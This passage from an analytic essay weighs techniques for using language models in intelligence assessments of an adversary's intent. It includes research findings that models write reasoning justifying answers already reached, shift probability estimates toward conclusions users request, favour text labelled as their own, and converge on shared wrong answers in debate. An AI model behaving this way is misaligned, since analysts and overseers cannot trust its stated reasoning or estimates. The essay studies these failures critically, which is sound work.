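Two simpler prompts, both adapted from experiments on people, have better evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues tried them in the game where models guess a hidden rule by testing sets of three numbers. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one property of the last set it tested and construct a new set with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" asks the model to find two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. A set that breaks the model's first rule is then an example of the second rule instead of a failure.

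| | Usual instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success of six models that write out reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average success of five models that don't | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the models that write out their reasoning. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 41% to 61% with Think-in-Opposites when it wrote out its reasoning. With the prompt, its attempts at refutation rose from about one for every seven confirming tests to about one for every two. Models that didn't write out their reasoning gained little from one prompt and did slightly worse with the other.

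Training can make the habit partly permanent. The researchers trained a small model on answers it had given under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then tested it without the prompt. With up to five retries after being told it was wrong, the model solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 33% before the training. A model four times larger improved too little to rule out chance.

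An analyst could adapt both prompts to the border case. The first would become "What would we expect to see if State A were not holding an exercise?" With the second, the analyst would ask the model to profile a real exercise and an attack disguised as one, then sort each report under the profile it fits better.

Unlike State A, though, the game gives quick, truthful answers. The prompts also mainly help a model choose what to look for next, so they may help less when it has already seen the field hospitals and explained them away.

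### A matrix can be as fluent as a story

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a page of practitioners' notes, calls doing the whole ACH procedure in a single prompt a "known failure mode". The hypotheses the model writes first influence how it rates the evidence. *Evidence Matrix Reasoning* makes a related point about ordinary prompting, which has the model list hypotheses, find evidence, weigh it and choose an answer all at once. The practitioners' notes describe a design in which the model only fills in the matrix cells, which takes seconds even for a large matrix, and ordinary software works out the result.

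Separating the steps prevents bad arithmetic, but it can't correct a biased rating. The earlier border matrix had four items of evidence and three hypotheses, so twelve cells. Its final scores were −2 for an exercise, −1 for a bluff and −2 for an attack. Suppose a model biased towards the exercise hypothesis rates the field hospitals as consistent with it (+1 instead of −2), and adds a sensible sentence about realistic medical training. The scores become 0, −1 and −2, so an exercise now ranks first and an attack last. The other eleven cells are unchanged, the model can cite a genuine report for every row, and the arithmetic is right. A supervisor might well trust this matrix more than a paragraph containing the same mistake.

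Models can also too easily add rows that count the same evidence twice. The original calculation treated the field hospitals and the blood supplies as a single item, because an army that sends one usually sends the other. If a model lists them separately and gives each the probabilities assigned to the combined item, Bayes' rule raises the calculated chance of an attack from 52% to about 91% without any new evidence. An analyst who receives a matrix with fifty rows therefore needs to check how many independent observations it contains.

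In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk on using language models to run structured techniques, Roberts (2025) quotes a definition of structured analysis in which "internal thought processes are externalized" so that others can build on them. A human analyst's matrix shows at least part of the analyst's thinking, but a model may have written its matrix to fit an answer it had already reached.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in small models. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, they had copies of a model read each other's answers and then reconsider. When a copy changed its answer, they checked what it would have said if forced to answer before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of these cases, depending on the model, it would already have given the new answer, compared with 13% to 35% when copies reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. Much of the reasoning that copies wrote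 after reading another copy's argument therefore justified a decision they had already made.

### Asking for the probability of the evidence

The matrix works better with probabilities instead of ratings. The analyst asks the model how likely field hospitals would be during an exercise, then asks the same about a bluff and an attack in separate conversations. Software uses Bayes' rule to combine the answers with the starting probabilities, which ACH omits. The questions are also narrow enough for an expert to check the model's answers.

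Suppose the analyst asks the model three times how likely State A is to set up field hospitals during an exercise, and gets 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of an attack is 52%, 32% or 21%. The assessment depends heavily on this number, so the analyst should look up how often State A's past exercises included field hospitals. If the model had written the whole assessment as a paragraph, the analyst would not have seen the number or how much it varied between answers.

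No trial seems to have tested whether this makes models better at judging intent. The probabilities could be inaccurate, and asking the model repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model is consistently wrong about how State A's army trains, it will answer 0.30 every time. The calculation also treats the items of evidence as independent, so somebody still has to remove the duplicate rows.

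### Debate between models

Another popular idea is to have several models debate. Batra and colleagues tested three small open models on 2,400 questions about facts, reasoning, moral judgement and safety. In each debate, three copies of one model answered separately, read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. The researchers compared this with a vote on the first answers and with copies that reconsidered their answers alone.

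On questions with a known answer, debate was more accurate than the first vote by about 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, though the smaller gain is uncertain. But all three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3 to 7 points. A reader who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often.

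The researchers also estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth, using the formula 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is. The result is 3 if the copies' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they had first disagreed, three copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. Using the earlier figures, if three reviewers all predicted no attack after debating this long, a 52% estimate should fall only to about 21%, as it would with a single reviewer, rather than below 2%, as it would with three independent ones.

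Other studies support this. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to reach agreement. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates. In 65, the models reinforced one another's mistakes, and in 17 a model gave the right answer but the final step did not select it.

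Using different models may not solve the problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated whether answers were correct, and the best mixed group scored 84.5%, below the 87.8% its strongest member scored alone. Having another model decide may not help either, because *Minority Sentinel* (2026) warns that when a shared bias makes the majority wrong, a model acting as judge will probably make the same mistake. These accuracy results come from questions with known answers, and many of the models were small, so larger ones could be harder to sway.

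The evidence favours collecting separate answers and keeping them separate. Disagreement between them is a reason to investigate, but agreement should count for less than it seems to, because even models that never communicate may not be independent if they read the same file. *Analytica* (2026) reports that different methods of analysis tended to agree when they used the same evidence and differed only in how they combined it. If every model works from a summary that leaves out the blood supplies, five drafts will miss them just as one would.

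*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses software faults in heavy vehicles. Each model in the system must record evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. This rule is worth borrowing because it gives a supervisor a specific claim to check. The system also treats agreement between its models as corroboration, but the results on debate make that hard to justify unless the models' errors are known to be independent.

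A model should also review its draft as if somebody else had written it. When Batra and colleagues relabelled an answer from another copy of the model as the model's own, without changing a word, the model favoured it more. The label had about 40 times as much effect as moving the text elsewhere in the prompt. Presenting the draft as a colleague's work in a fresh conversation should therefore produce a harsher review, though the reviewer would still have the same training as the author.

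### The model as devil's advocate

A model can also argue against the analyst's draft, a role in which errors shared between models matter less. If the draft says State A is conducting a military exercise, the model can point out that it never mentions the field hospitals, even if the model is wrong about State A.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member who disagreed with the group said the AI made them feel less isolated. That could help in an intelligence office, where a junior analyst may be reluctant to contradict a senior one. But the reported effect on decisions was subtle, and another participant thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group should save its energy. A machine is probably even easier to dismiss than a human devil's advocate.

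An analyst shouldn't estimate the chance of an attack by asking a model to argue that one is coming, because Allen and Peterson found that models shift their estimates towards the conclusion a user asks for. The analyst can keep the objections the model raises, check each against the reports and ignore any probability that comes with them.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes a gentler approach, in which the model extends the analyst's own reasoning without offering a rival opinion. This should keep the analyst in practice at thinking problems through. But it builds on whatever the analyst already believes. An analyst who starts out believing that the adversary's activity is an exercise may end up with a more elaborate case for that belief.

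### Playing the adversary

An analyst can adapt red hat analysis to a language model by asking it to role-play State A's leader and reason as that leader would. The CIA's chatbot role-plays real presidents and prime ministers in this way.

The main worry is that the simulated leader will be too reasonable. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) notes that training on human feedback tends to soften controversial positions. *Mirror Imaging* says that models asked to play hostile actors often sanitise those actors' behaviour, though it reports no experiment that measures this. The tendency can't be universal, because the models in Payne's war game threatened cities and launched nuclear strikes. A simulated leader could be too peaceful or too aggressive, and the analyst has no easy way to tell which.

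The design of a simulation can also rule out surprises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) prompts a single model to make decisions for five governments, choosing three actions for each government per round from a supplied list. This makes the models easy to compare. But an adversary planning a surprise may do something that isn't on the list, and five governments played by one model may all share its outlook. Using a separate conversation for each government would help with the shared outlook, especially if each conversation contained only what that government would know and left out, for example, other governments' secret assessments.

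An analyst can test for projection by asking the same model, in another conversation, what it would do in the leader's position. If its answers always match those it gave when playing the leader, the role-play has added little. If they differ, the model could be drawing on real knowledge of the leader or on a stereotype, and the analyst can tell which only by checking against the leader's past decisions. For now, role-play is better for suggesting what State A might do than for estimating how likely it is. No one seems to have tested whether it improves forecasts of real leaders.

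### Making the analyst commit first

Other remedies change the analyst's behaviour instead of the model's. These steps, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by hiding the advice until they have answered or by asking them why it might be wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) surveys earlier trials and reports that these steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in simple, one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Explanations may therefore help less in intent assessment, where checking a claim about a leader's plans can take as long as making one. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding a language model's analysis to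 an AI's recommendation did not significantly improve people's decisions.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a trial in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three steps meant to force them to think failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This trial is the more relevant to intelligence work, because it also involved predicting what someone would do from incomplete evidence.

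These steps also annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs which most reduced overreliance in earlier research were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. If an agency imposes these steps on every draft, analysts will probably type something meaningless to get past the screen. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that people who reject good advice forgo its benefits, so an analyst who learns to distrust everything also loses out.

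An analyst assessing intent could record a probability for each explanation before opening the model's draft. If the analyst wrote 50% for an attack and the draft gives 15%, somebody can then explain the 35-point gap. Without that record, the analyst might drift to 15% without noticing. Recording several probabilities rather than one answer matters because people who have committed to an answer may defend it, which would replace automation bias with premature closure.

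Writing down a judgement before reading the model's draft also protects analysts only if they have seen the evidence itself. If they read a model-written summary that leaves out the line about blood supplies, they will put the chance of an attack at 10%, then find that the model's draft agrees with them because its summary had already shaped their judgement.

### Rival drafts and traced claims

An agency could also have the model write the strongest case for each explanation, with the same length and polish, so that readers don't favour one because it is better written. The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a study in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they saw reasons a claim might be true alongside reasons it might be false. It also cites evidence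 that a second opinion can sometimes reduce overreliance.

Two equally well-written drafts, one arguing for an exercise and the other for an attack, may create a different error by making readers think the two are about equally likely. Before the hospitals appeared, an exercise was seven times as likely as an attack. Each draft should therefore include the probability of its explanation, ideally worked out separately from the writing.

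Requiring a source for every claim is easier to enforce. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks documents into claims, evidence and the assumptions connecting them, and links each piece to its source. The model can propose changes to the argument, but they take effect only when the user accepts them. Users can set a source aside to see how much of the argument depends on it.

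In the system's intelligence scenario, an analyst compares the claim that the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years with the claim that it can't. The system fills in an ACH-style matrix from five public reports, and the evidence doesn't help decide between them. Much of it describes conditions that both claims take for granted, such as reliance on China and limited American production of magnets. Showing this is an advantage of the matrix, since a fluent summary could easily have presented the same facts as support for one side.

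A medical scenario shows why counting sources isn't enough. The system found sixteen pieces of evidence that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and four against. Twelve of the sixteen came from studies in mice, and a trial in patients had failed. The argument relied on results in mice carrying over to people. None of the documents stated this assumption, so the system marked it as inferred. In the border case, "exercises rarely include field hospitals" might be an assumption of this kind. Marking it will show the analyst that no report supports it, but not whether it is true.

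Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios themselves to demonstrate the system. They also showed it to four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, who saw value in keeping arguments traceable to their sources. They did not measure whether the system improved anyone's conclusions.

### Official standards and Pfaff's proposals

Intelligence Community Directive 203 already sets nine standards for assessments by US intelligence analysts. They must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, show why the subject matters to the reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgements, be accurate, and use visual material where it helps.

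A language model can meet most of these through wording alone. "We considered whether State A is preparing an attack but judge this less likely" satisfies a reviewer looking for alternatives, even if the possibility had no influence on the estimate. The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with its analytic standards, so one model could approve sentences that another wrote to meet the same checklist. Removing the hospitals from the file, as suggested earlier, would be a stronger check.

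Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argues that current policy isn't ready for this. In June 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published Pfaff's research note *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, which makes five recommendations:

1. Require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used.
2. Emphasise or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
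3. Combine several AI models with human judgement, so that the tools don't push everyone towards the same answer.
4. Train analysts to understand AI's limitations and evaluate its output critically.
5. Keep audit logs, validate results and review cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

The first recommendation would fix a weakness in current rules, under which a reader can learn that AI was involved but not what it did. Recording the prompts would also reveal leading questions, such as one that assumes the activity is an exercise. The second and third recommendations have less support, because structured techniques have a mixed record with both people and models, and several models can make the same error. Analysts' own judgement helps only if they form it before reading the models' answers.

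Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short training course might increase reliance on the model. Practice at finding planted errors, with immediate feedback, would probably help more than a lecture on hallucinations.

Pfaff also argues that AI cannot think, partly because a language model answers no when asked whether it can reason. That is weak evidence, since a model's description of itself is only more generated text. But the recommendations don't depend on this claim, because they would be just as useful for a model that reasons well but sometimes misjudges an adversary.

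The fifth recommendation may be the most valuable in the long run. The Cipher Brief proposes storing each judgement exactly as the analyst made it and scoring it once the outcome is known. According to the article, this makes accuracy measurable but does not make analysts more accurate. Agencies should store models' judgements in the same way, along with the model version and the evidence it was given. Reviewing only the mistakes, as Pfaff suggests, would repeat the old problem of learning only from failures.

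The table sets the main errors against the techniques that might reduce them.

| Error | Candidate technique | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging | The model plays the adversary | Concerns about sanitised role-play, but no trial of its accuracy | Forecasts of real leaders' decisions that the model can't have read about |
| Plausible-story bias | The model gives the probability of each item of evidence under each hypothesis, and software combines them | Follows from Bayes' rule, but apparently untested on intent | Whether the model's probabilities are any good |
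| Premature closure through a missing explanation | The model chooses from a set of structured techniques | Zhong and colleagues: no average gain overall, but 12 of 15 models improved on accident investigation | Military and diplomatic cases, scored for truth as well as quality |
| Premature closure through seeking confirmation | Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal prompts | Jhaveri and colleagues: success rose from 42% to 56% in models that write out reasoning | Evidence that is slow, ambiguous or staged |
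| Analyst's attachment to a first explanation | The model acts as devil's advocate | Made a dissenter feel less isolated, with a subtle effect on decisions | Whether analysts' judgements become more accurate |
| Automation bias | The analyst records probabilities before reading the draft | Forcing steps helped in simple tasks but failed in a trial with 373 people | Trials with serving analysts and realistic drafts |
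| Errors shared by several models | Debate or voting | Batra and colleagues: debate beat voting by about a point at most, and unanimous errors rose by 3 to 7 points compared with reconsidering alone | A source of evidence or expertise that the models don't share |
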